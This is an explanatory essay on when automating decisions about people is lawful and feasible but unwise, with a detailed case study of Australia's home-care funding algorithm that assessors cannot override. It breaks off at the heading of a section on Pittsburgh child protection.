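# When automating a decision is lawful and feasible but unwise: accountability, context and public trust

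## What it means for automation to be lawful and workable but unwise

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that an official, manager or professional would otherwise make, such as whether someone gets a loan, a welfare benefit, a visa or a school place, or loses their job. Governments and companies have done this for decades with ordinary programs. Machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, has widened the range of decisions they can automate. Automation is lawful and workable but unwise when the law permits it and the technology does what its supplier promised, yet the institution would still do better to leave the decision with a person. This problem is narrower than that of systems that break the law or fail to work, which most of the public argument concerns.

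That makes three questions to keep apart. May an institution automate this decision? Can it? Should it?

Suppose a nursery's contract with parents says that a child loses her place once fees are thirty days overdue. The owner is tired of chasing people, so she buys a payments system that sends the cancellation automatically on day thirty-one. The contract allows this and so, with some safeguards, does British data protection law. The software can do it easily, since it only has to count days. But in one family, the father went into hospital on day five, and the mother mentioned this to the woman at the front desk, who told her not to worry. None of that is in the payments log, so the place goes to the next child on the waiting list. When the mother rings up, the staff can tell her only that the system did it, and other parents hear the story at the gate.

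The first two answers were correct. The law sets a minimum for how the owner treats people, and a working system meets the specification she bought it for. She could satisfy both and still have been unwise to hand over the decision. She was always entitled to cancel the place by hand on day thirty-one, but plenty of owners in her position wouldn't have done it. The third answer isn't always no. If she had automated the reminder letters instead, hardly anyone would have minded.

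### What the software takes over

The nursery's system makes an automated decision because its output fixes the outcome and no person can decide otherwise at that point. If it had listed the overdue families for the owner to review on Monday morning, it would have been decision support, meaning output that a person considers before deciding. The owner would then have had an override, the power to replace the system's result in an individual case.

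The distinction between decision support and automated decisions is harder to maintain in practice than on paper. An owner who approves the whole list every Monday without reading it could override the system but never does. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, can turn decision support into something very close to an automated decision while the institution still says that a human decides.

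Where the decision rule came from also matters. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three things that people group together as automation.

An institution can put a written rule into code, as the nursery did and as government agencies do when they automate eligibility checks for benefits under an existing policy. Programmers may mistranslate the policy, or find it too vague to code and quietly settle the vague parts themselves, which amounts to making policy. The software may also have bugs. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years based on evidence from a faulty computer system.

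If there is no written rule, an institution can train a model to imitate past human decisions. The nursery could train one on ten years of a previous manager's choices about who got extra time. The model would reproduce her habits, including the bad ones, and would look more objective than she did. It might also match her decisions for the wrong reasons. The textbook's example is an essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Its marks may track the teachers' fairly well, because good writers tend to use such words, but it does not assess whether the essay makes sense.

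Prediction is a bigger departure. The institution picks an outcome it cares about, uses a computer to find patterns in the data that forecast it, and acts on the forecast. The nursery would estimate which families are likely never to pay and cancel their places early, even if no manager had ever decided that way. Most of the argument is then about the choice of target, and institutions often choose a target because they already have data on it. Police who want to forecast crime mostly have records of arrests, which depend on where officers were looking. Even with a perfect crime forecast, they would still have to work out how to reduce crime.

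A complaint about one kind of automation does not necessarily apply to the others. Coding a written rule does not make the rule itself better or worse. A predictive model can be accurate even if nobody would have defended the target it was built to predict, had they been asked.

### The case for automating

The case for automating decisions is strong, partly because people decide inconsistently. Two applicants with identical facts get different answers because they applied on different days or drew different officers. This is unfair to whoever got the worse answer, and it makes it hard for anyone to plan around the decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who take this analysis from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, treat such inconsistency as one form of arbitrariness. Coding a written rule addresses it directly, because somebody has to fix the scheme in advance and the software then applies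 it the same way every time. The nursery manager who waives the deadline for a sick father may also waive it for her friends and refuse to waive it for a mother she finds rude, while a program that counts days would apply the same deadline to all of them.

Speed and cost also favor automation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges in *SB 947* (2026), its analysis of a bill to restrict these systems, that they work far more efficiently and at a far larger scale than humans can. Slow decisions also do harm, because someone who waits three months for a thoughtful caseworker goes three months without the money. And on many prediction tasks, statistical formulas outperform experienced professionals.

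A less obvious advantage of predictive models is that anyone building one has to name its target, which people can then argue about. Committees that write rules by discussion often leave their purposes unclear. The textbook cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, although relieving such households looks closer to the basic purpose of housing aid. The authorities may have intended this, but their deliberations rarely gave the reason.

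Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that automation can remove the protections that bureaucracies have built up around individual officials' decisions. One person rarely has full discretion over welfare, credit or university admission. Bureaucracies make these decisions, and because individual officials are inscrutable and prone to error, bureaucracies have acquired duties to give reasons, consider the relevant facts and hear appeals. Defenders of automation sometimes say it is odd to demand explanations from software when humans are black boxes too, but on this account they should compare software with a bureaucracy rather than a lone human. The argument seems right for a welfare office. It is weaker for a small employer who fires people on a whim and has never heard an appeal, where software with a notice and a complaints address might be an improvement.

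Automation has real benefits, but they don't by themselves make it lawful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, treats consistency and speed as key benefits in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026). But it says they are not enough on their own to make automated processing "necessary", which is the test for most of the legal grounds an organisation can use. An organisation also can't pass that test merely by having chosen to run its business in a way that needs automation. The test can be met, however. In one of the regulator's examples, an employer expecting a large number of applications concludes that it can reasonably automate shortlisting, provided it weighs the effect on applicants and puts safeguards in place.

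### Why the law can't answer the third question

One might hope that legislators had already worked out which decisions belong with people. They have tried, and they keep changing their minds.

The starting point in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts that require such a decision, laws that authorise it and explicit consent. Article 22 remains in force, but the GDPR is under revision. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed its position on a package of changes, which Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises. That position is not law. Negotiations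 with the European Parliament will start only when its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as one from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme based on safeguards. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), an organisation may take significant decisions by software alone if it tells the people affected about the decisions, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, where the organisation needs explicit consent or a narrower legal justification. The new rules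 came into force on 5 February 2026 and, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026), apply only to decisions taken from that date.

In the British scheme, these safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, meaning those without "meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves that phrase mostly open. Whoever applies it must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, and a minister may later make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count. For the intelligence services, the same section uses a much weaker test, under which a decision isn't "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. The owner who approves her Monday list without scrutiny would pass that test, but it's unclear whether she would pass the ordinary one.

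In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required human review of firing and disciplinary decisions made by software. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that he agreed employers can misuse these tools but called the restrictions "overly broad" and objected to notification duties for "even the most innocuous tools". On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that it omits hiring and promotion, which the vetoed bill had covered, and protects employees but not independent contractors.

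The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result, discard the result if that person can't corroborate it, and give the worker a written notice with contact details for someone who can tell them more. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It doesn't define "primarily relies", and litigation is expected to test that gap, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

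The corroboration rule has a further weakness. The human may check the result against supervisors' evaluations or witness interviews, but also against the data that produced it. Someone who rereads the same attendance log will find the same absences. If the log was accurate but left out the reason for them, this review will confirm the mistake.

From 1 July 2027, this statute will stop California employers from letting software fire someone. The software and the workers will be the same as they were the day before, so whether the practice is wise must depend on something other than the date.

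### Three limits on what to hand over

The idea that being able to automate a decision doesn't mean one should is nearly as old as the practice. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic case for it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks back into questions, and he was appalled that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated treatment. He argued that computers should not do work that depends on respect and understanding between people, even if they can. Improving the machine would not answer that objection. The three limits that follow are more practical, and an institution can sometimes address them by changing how it uses a system.

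The best-known slogan on the subject, "A computer can never be held accountable", comes from a photographed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. The page concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, tried to trace the page. A Twitter user seems to have been the first to share it online, in February 2017, and later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. IBM's corporate archive couldn't find the presentation, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for it is the photograph and the owner's word.

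The argument is also incomplete, because a computer's inability to answer for a decision shows only that someone else must. If the nursery's owner is ready to explain each cancellation and put it right, someone is accountable, whether a person or a computer made the cancellation. The problem arises when nobody is ready to do this.

**Accountability** means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to those entitled to ask, and can face consequences for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a boss or the public. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Any system can be checked for each of these elements. At the nursery, the mother has questions,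 but the woman at the desk didn't make the decision, the owner has never looked at the case, and the supplier has never heard of the family. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note, following Helen Nissenbaum, that software often spreads accountability in this way until no one seems responsible for the decision. California's requirement of a named contact is meant to fix this, but it will work only if the contact has some knowledge of the decision and some power to change it.

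**Context** means the facts that bear on a case but are not among the system's inputs, such as the father's hospital stay and what the woman at the desk told the mother. To automate a decision, an institution must list in advance everything that will count, and people can then offer only the evidence that fits a field on the form. The textbook describes an American assessment for state-paid carers that used a form with a question about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

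When someone notices that an automated system leaves out a relevant fact, its designers can add a field for it, and good designers often do. But they can't add a field for a circumstance nobody has thought of yet. Discretion, the authority to judge a case on its facts where the rules don't settle it, is most useful in those cases. It also allows favoritism, because a manager who can consider the sick father's story can also make exceptions for her friends. Whether considering context does more good than harm is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of decision.

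**Public trust** is people's willingness to rely on an institution's decisions, whether or not they are right to. Institutions need it because people who think a decision-maker is abusing its power find ways to resist, often through the courts. Accuracy doesn't guarantee trust. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points to social media companies, which made it far easier for people to speak and organise but still faced a revolt over who had given them the right to set the rules. He argues that when people can't tell why a system acted as it did, even its correct decisions look arbitrary. Distrust also spreads to people the system hasn't acted against. The parents at the gate had paid on time, but they now wonder what the system might do to them.

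### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

It would be convenient if trust were the whole story, because then an institution could run a survey and automate whatever people put up with. But legitimacy is the entitlement to make a decision for others, and that is a different thing from their acceptance of it. (Abiri uses the word in the opposite way, for the public's belief that power is rightful. Sociologists since Max Weber have mostly done the same, and it causes endless confusion.)

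Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue for separating legitimacy from public approval. Someone who calls it illegitimate for police to identify suspects by facial recognition is claiming that the police lack the right to do so, and she could be correct even if most people disagreed. The public can also be badly informed. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out.

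Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap between belief and entitlement to be wider than usual with automated systems. People stop questioning things they use every day, calculation looks objective, and companies keep the workings secret, so outsiders have little to judge by. Public silence may therefore mean that the system is fine, or that nobody knows what it does. Stone and Mittelstadt still think public opinion matters, because an institution that fears losing support may well behave better, but they deny that opinion can give an institution that entitlement.

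Good performance cannot establish who is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in separating that question from how decisions should be made and what ends they may pursue. A magistrate is entitled to set a defendant's bail because she was appointed to the role, not because she is shrewder than a passer-by. A more accurate risk score improves how that power is exercised but does not settle who should hold it. Stone and Mittelstadt agree with Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that this question comes before any question about fairness, although they also list those three among the writers who blur legitimacy with other virtues.

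Not every automated system needs a fresh mandate. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a company which may already hire and fire under ordinary law keeps that right when it buys software. They worry about power that automation creates or moves. When American courts began to use COMPAS, a commercial score of how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial, the firm behind it gained influence over who stayed in jail, though nobody had appointed it to that role. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale at the nursery. The parents signed a contract with the owner, and she set the thirty-day rule. If the thirty days were instead the supplier's default setting, which she never looked at, a software company the parents have never dealt with would be deciding when their children lose their places, even if no parent complained.

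## Australia's home-care funding algorithm, which assessors cannot overrule

Australia has automated the decision about how much public money an older person gets for help at home. The Support at Home program, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as cleaning, cooking and gardening so that people can delay or avoid moving into a nursing home. A professional assessor interviews each applicant, and an algorithm then sets the amount. Neither the assessor nor the official who signs the decision can change the amount, even if the assessor thinks it is wrong.

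The process is an automated decision, though it looks like decision support because people do so much of the work. It takes some detail to see where their influence stops.

### From the interview to the signature

The assessor works for an organisation contracted by the federal health department, which awarded $1.5 billion in assessment contracts in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. As she interviews the applicant, she fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about the person's physical, cognitive and social needs that includes eleven validated clinical tests to use as required. This can take three hours for someone with complex needs. Officials told a Senate hearing that about 24% of assessments happen by phone, as The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*.

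Two algorithms then process the answers. The first determines funding. It can find the applicant ineligible, place her in an older program that offers more basic help, or assign her to one of eight Support at Home levels. The second assigns her a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money. When The Medical Republic asked about the technology for *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, the department replied that it knew of no AI in these assessments. The funding algorithm follows written rules. The difference matters little to an applicant, since the result binds her either way.

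Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second covers how well her needs are already met. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make life harder for one person than for another with the same abilities and help. It uses regression equations, which weight each factor based on patterns in data. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but not these equations.

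The algorithm is partly a written rule in code and partly a statistical model. Ideally, the model's builders would have followed a large number of people after their assessments to see what care they needed and whether it worked. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* finds no public evidence that anybody did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support each person would need from the answers on the form. If the equations rest on those estimates, they can at best match the estimate an expert would make from the form.

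Suppose the assessor learns that the applicant's daughter, who cooks for her every evening, is moving to Perth next month. If no question covers this, the assessor can type it into a free-text box, but the algorithm doesn't use that text. Officials told the hearing that these notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out the services the person could use. The daughter's move can therefore affect which services the plan recommends, but not the budget for them.

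The result then goes to an assessment delegate, the official who holds the legal power to decide. Julia Atkinson, who runs home support operations at the department, said the delegate checks whether the assessor filled in the tool properly. She said the decision consisted of running the algorithm and confirming that it accurately represented the person. A delegate who finds a wrong answer can ask for it to be corrected up to 42 days after the decision. If all the answers are right but the result still looks wrong, the delegate has to approve it.

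A one-level mistake costs a person between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, depending on the level, according to the Hindustan Times article. Level 1 is worth $10,731 a year and level 8 is worth $78,106, so the average step between levels is about $9,600. Even the smallest step is about half of what a person on level 1 receives. If an hour of help costs $100, a one-level mistake would take away between one and four hours a week.

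The priority algorithm can do harm even when the funding amount is right. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. SocialMag notes that one complaint doesn't show how often this happens. But for some diagnoses, a wait that long takes up much of the time a person has left. People with motor neurone disease live for an average of 27 months after diagnosis, according to MND Australia's *Response to Minister Rae’s comments on Aged Care assessment system* (2026).

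### Why the delegate has to accept the result

The delegate cannot overrule the algorithm because of the way the government wrote the law. Section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 lets her approve a person's access to services, and section 78 lets her set the funding level. But the Act requires her to set it by the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules lists the criteria for each level. On the department's reading, someone whose answers fit level 5 is on level 5, and the delegate would have no authority to approve level 6.

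In *Senate Speech*, opposition senator Scarr (2026) objected that section 81-10 doesn't mention overrides. He is right about the wording, but a rule that sets fixed criteria can exclude discretion without mentioning it. His other objection is harder to answer. He sits on the parliamentary committee that scrutinises such rules, and when these came before it there was no suggestion that guidance would stop assessors from overruling the tool, so senators could read every criterion without learning that assessors were about to lose this power.

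Keeping the override for home care would have required a different rule but no new technology, because in October 2025 the software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason. According to the department's papers, assessors could still use it for residential care and for short-term programs such as end-of-life care, but not to move somebody from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor how assessors used the function and raise any misuse with their employers.

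### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool when its developers first tested it. Prototyping began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played the older people. A national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the national trial data for the department, mainly to judge whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before letting it determine funding. It excluded from its review the question of whether the system could operate without a human decision-maker. The department had not yet decided how much of the final say a person would keep. Taylor Fry also found that some assessments had produced little data. Fewer than 3% of participants took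 the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors made little use of the cognition tests until the department reminded them partway through the trial.

Officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget. When senators asked who had made that decision, Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, said it was "made by government". That may well be accurate, but it did not identify anyone the senators could question about the reasons.

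Assessors heard about the change much later. The department scheduled the new edition of its assessment manual for 31 October 2025, the day before the change took effect, and prepared a script for calls to the assessment organisations. In the script, the department says it has "clarified" when assessors may override. One of the expected questions listed in the same document is blunter and begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer is that the algorithm rests on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors use their judgement when they complete the tool. Another question is whether assessors could override the algorithm for First Nations people, and the answer is no, though they should consider using culturally appropriate tests. The answer to a question about whether the algorithm considers hardship describes the three layers but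 doesn't mention hardship.

The papers give two reasons for the change. One is that section 81-10 does not allow overrides, which explains why officials must follow the rule but not why the government wrote it. The other is that older people with similar needs should get the same funding wherever they live.

### The case for consistent rules

This second reason is serious. Pugh told the hearing that under the previous program, people with similar clinical needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25% of packages at level four, the top level of the old scheme, but in some jurisdictions they approved as many as 60% at that level. He added that some people received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent package money.

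Funding is limited, and on 30 June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. An assessor sees only the person in front of her, but if she is generous, someone else waits longer. The government's design has people do what they seem best at, such as noticing that a proud man is exaggerating how well he manages the stairs, and uses a fixed formula to weigh all the answers. It would be rash to assume without evidence that professionals who override a formula generally improve on it.

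Some of the evidence is weaker than it seems. The gap between 25% and 60% probably does reflect inconsistent assessors, but the older people who apply in one place may also be frailer than those who apply in another. People can leave money unspent because they got too much or because they couldn't find anyone to provide the services. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity for a more recent underspend of $1.4 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Limited capacity could also explain a good part of the $4 billion.

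Speed, one of the usual arguments for automation, hardly applies here. As of October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days. Removing the assessors' override does not shorten that wait, because the interview takes as long as before. The case for removing it has to rest on consistency and budget control.

The algorithm delivers only part of that consistency. It gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors can still record different answers for the same person, particularly if one visits her at home and the other phones her. An assessor who knows the questionnaire well could also mark someone as slightly frailer than she is, to reach the level the assessor thinks is right. This would in effect override the algorithm without anyone having to give a reason. Pugh himself said that the tool is only as strong as the information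 entered into it.

### The objections

Lynda Henderson, one of the sharpest critics, helped to design the assessment and does not object to using a structured one, but she has said she feels "fury" about what became of it. In remarks that Scarr read to the Senate, she called the scoring algorithm ridiculously simplistic and said the worst thing the government did was to stop assessors from overriding it.

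Each of the eleven clinical tests has its own error rate, and the Hindustan Times article argues that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. They might, but errors in different directions can also cancel out. The article's more serious concern is that the algorithm may systematically provide less funding than experts would recommend. Those errors would all be in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel out. The formula could treat people in the same position consistently and still give each of them $5,000 too little.

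Rae argued that the tool applies consistent rules. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, replied that the system was still falling short for people whose disease progresses quickly. Treating two people alike because they gave the same answers is fair only if the answers capture the differences that matter. Two people may both need help with dressing today, but if one of them will be unable to swallow by winter, a clinician would consider their needs different.

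Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has more than 150 examples of older people who got the wrong result, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. If the examples are accurate, the algorithm makes mistakes, but a collection of complaints can't show how often. Providers also earn more from larger packages, so ideally an independent clinician would review the cases.

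The government has mostly responded by talking about inputs. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reported that Rae told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". This is true, but the complaint was about what happens after assessors have entered everything. The department has also attributed wrong results to what assessors entered, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, so assessors take the blame for results they cannot change.

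### Why the review figures don't give an error rate

An applicant who disagrees with her level can ask the department in writing to review it, within 28 days of getting the notice. At the time of the Senate hearing about 800 people had asked. The department had finished 181 of those reviews and had reached a different decision in 24, or 13%. By the time a bill to restore the override was before the Senate, Aged Care Guide could give a fuller count:

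| Outcome of the review request | Number | Share of the 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Excluding withdrawn and invalid requests, reviewers changed 132 of 224 decisions, or 59%. That figure alone does not show that the algorithm is wrong more often than it is right.

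Review outcomes are a poor guide to how often the algorithm gets a level wrong, because the people who ask for a review are mostly those who think they got too little. People whose level is about right have no reason to ask, and those who got too much have a good reason not to. The department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If the new system handles a similar number in a year, 132 changed decisions would be less than 0.1% of them, but that figure would understate the error rate because many people with a wrong result never ask for a review. They often don't know how the tool arrived at their score, and the process can be slow and stressful for someone already struggling to manage at home.

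The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret. Some applicants may have accepted an explanation or got a new assessment instead, and others may have given up or died.

A reviewer can correct a wrong answer recorded by the assessor. But if reviewers have to apply the same section 81-10 criteria as the delegate, as the wording of the law suggests, they will affirm any result that follows from correct answers, even one that every clinician would think too low. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions may be of that kind, and these are the cases in which assessors want an override. Some of the 132 changed decisions may reflect an assessor's mistake, in which case they would not be evidence against the algorithm.

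To measure the error rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of applicants, have experienced clinicians assess them without seeing the algorithm's result, and compare the clinicians' assessments with the algorithm's. Following the same people for a year would be better, since clinicians can also be wrong.

### The Ombudsman's findings

On 26 October 2026, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a 104-page report finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He examined how the department built, explained and supervised it. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reported that Anderson said many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate. However, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation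 didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one.

He confirmed that the law gives assessors no power to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. One of his ten recommendations was legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision in such cases, or where the result isn't in the older person's best interests.

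Anderson also found that the public couldn't learn how the tool turns answers into results, and called it a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an email the department later released that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because someone with the equations can work out why the algorithm put a person on level 3, but applicants and their families didn't have them. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. If they can't, an applicant has little chance of contesting her level effectively, because she can't tell which answer reduced her funding.

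In its response, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had already acknowledged there was no consultation on the final algorithm. The trial was designed to collect data for building a classification system, not to test the finished system under the current rules, when nobody can correct it.

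The department also didn't enforce the quality controls in its contracts or check that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. This weakens the government's own argument, because a design that depends on skilled people gathering good information requires the department to make sure they are skilled.

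Anderson's harshest finding was that the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had itself designed, and might still not understand them, Orange City Life reported. Yet the department's script for its calls in October 2025 had assured assessment organisations that the change rested on "clear legal guidance". An institution should be sure what the law says before it takes a power away from its staff on the grounds that the law requires it.

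He thought a reasonable person would already "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He was judging whether the system deserves public trust, and didn't base this on a survey. His view is awkward for the government, because fairness and consistency were its reasons for removing the override.

### How this differs from Robodebt

Critics have repeatedly compared the tool with Robodebt, including Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel. Robodebt was a scheme of the late 2010s in which the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully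 reported no income. Averaging would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and the government would demand money back. The scheme was unlawful because entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average couldn't prove that she owed anything.

A royal commission later concluded that taking people out of the process was a key factor in the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quoted that conclusion in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the first of two reports on a different welfare system. The framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions, and can end their payments. The law required someone to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the software cancelled payments without that step. The second report, on the cancellations, came out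 on 9 December 2025. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department responsible, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

In both of these cases the software departed from the legislation, so a lawyer could find the fault by comparing the two, and the remedy was to follow the law. That comparison is much less useful in home care, because the government wrote the algorithm's criteria into the Rules. When an assessor says a result is clinically wrong, the department can answer that the law prescribes it.

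Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the Robodebt comparison doesn't quite work for another reason. Robodebt sent notices without anybody looking at the individual case, whereas an assessor still meets the older person. That is an improvement, because a good interviewer will catch many mistakes before they reach the algorithm. But the assessor has no more power over the algorithm's own mistakes than welfare staff had over a debt notice, though she knows much more about the person.

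The Ombudsman found one direct link between Robodebt and the home-care algorithm: the health department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission. The first was that automated government decisions come with a way to seek review, explanations in plain language and public access to the rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit these decisions.

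### Attempts to bring the override back

On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman acted, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The governing Labor party voted against it. The bill would let assessors use their clinical judgement to vary a result they believe is inaccurate. According to HelloCare (2026), it would also require notices to explain how the assessor used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment.

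Aged Care Insite describes the new power more narrowly, as applying when the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. An override that can only raise an assessment would help the people who are complaining now. It would also raise spending, and if some assessors used it far more than others, the old differences between regions could return. Requiring assessors to give reasons would make this easier to control, because the department could see which assessors overrode the tool most often and why. It could also find out where the algorithm keeps going wrong.

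The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In August the Senate voted against the automated assessments again, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation*, but the tool stayed in use. In November a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate what people need. They may be right, but their claim goes beyond the Ombudsman's evidence.

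*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that Rae promised some form of human oversight on the day the Senate passed the bill. The government's preferred option is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer a result they think is wrong to the department, but they won't be able to change it. An assessor who has spent three hours with an applicant will therefore have to persuade an official who has never met the applicant. Anderson doubts that this is enough. It could still work reasonably well if the official can depart from the algorithm and decides quickly, and if "exceptional" includes people with fast-moving diseases. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and expects to publish it in the first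 half of 2027.

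## What case workers and judges know that the data leave out

Australian assessors want their override back because they notice things about older people that the algorithm doesn't use. This justifies restoring it only if assessors are usually right when they disagree with the algorithm. Psychologists have argued about this since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing experts' judgement with formulas built from records of past cases.

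In its most famous example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of seeing a film on a Friday, because that is how often he has gone before. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance close to zero, but the formula has no input for broken legs, so it still gives 90%.

Meehl agreed that a clinician might notice something unusual that a formula misses, but he didn't conclude that people should have the last word. Such cases are rare and hunches are common, so someone who is free to make exceptions can easily see a reason for one where there is none. A clinician who says "This one is different" may have spotted something, or may just have a feeling. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes Meehl's way of finding out, which was to count how often the clinician is right when she says so. If the formula still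 does better, Meehl thought, people should ignore her.

Recht, who works on machine learning, cites a 2000 review in which William Grove and colleagues compared clinicians with statistical formulas on 136 predictions. The formula was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 predictions in 2006 and found that statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

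These figures put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to overrule a formula, but they can't show whether a particular override helps. The best evidence on that comes from American child protection and bail.

### A hotline call in Pittsburgh

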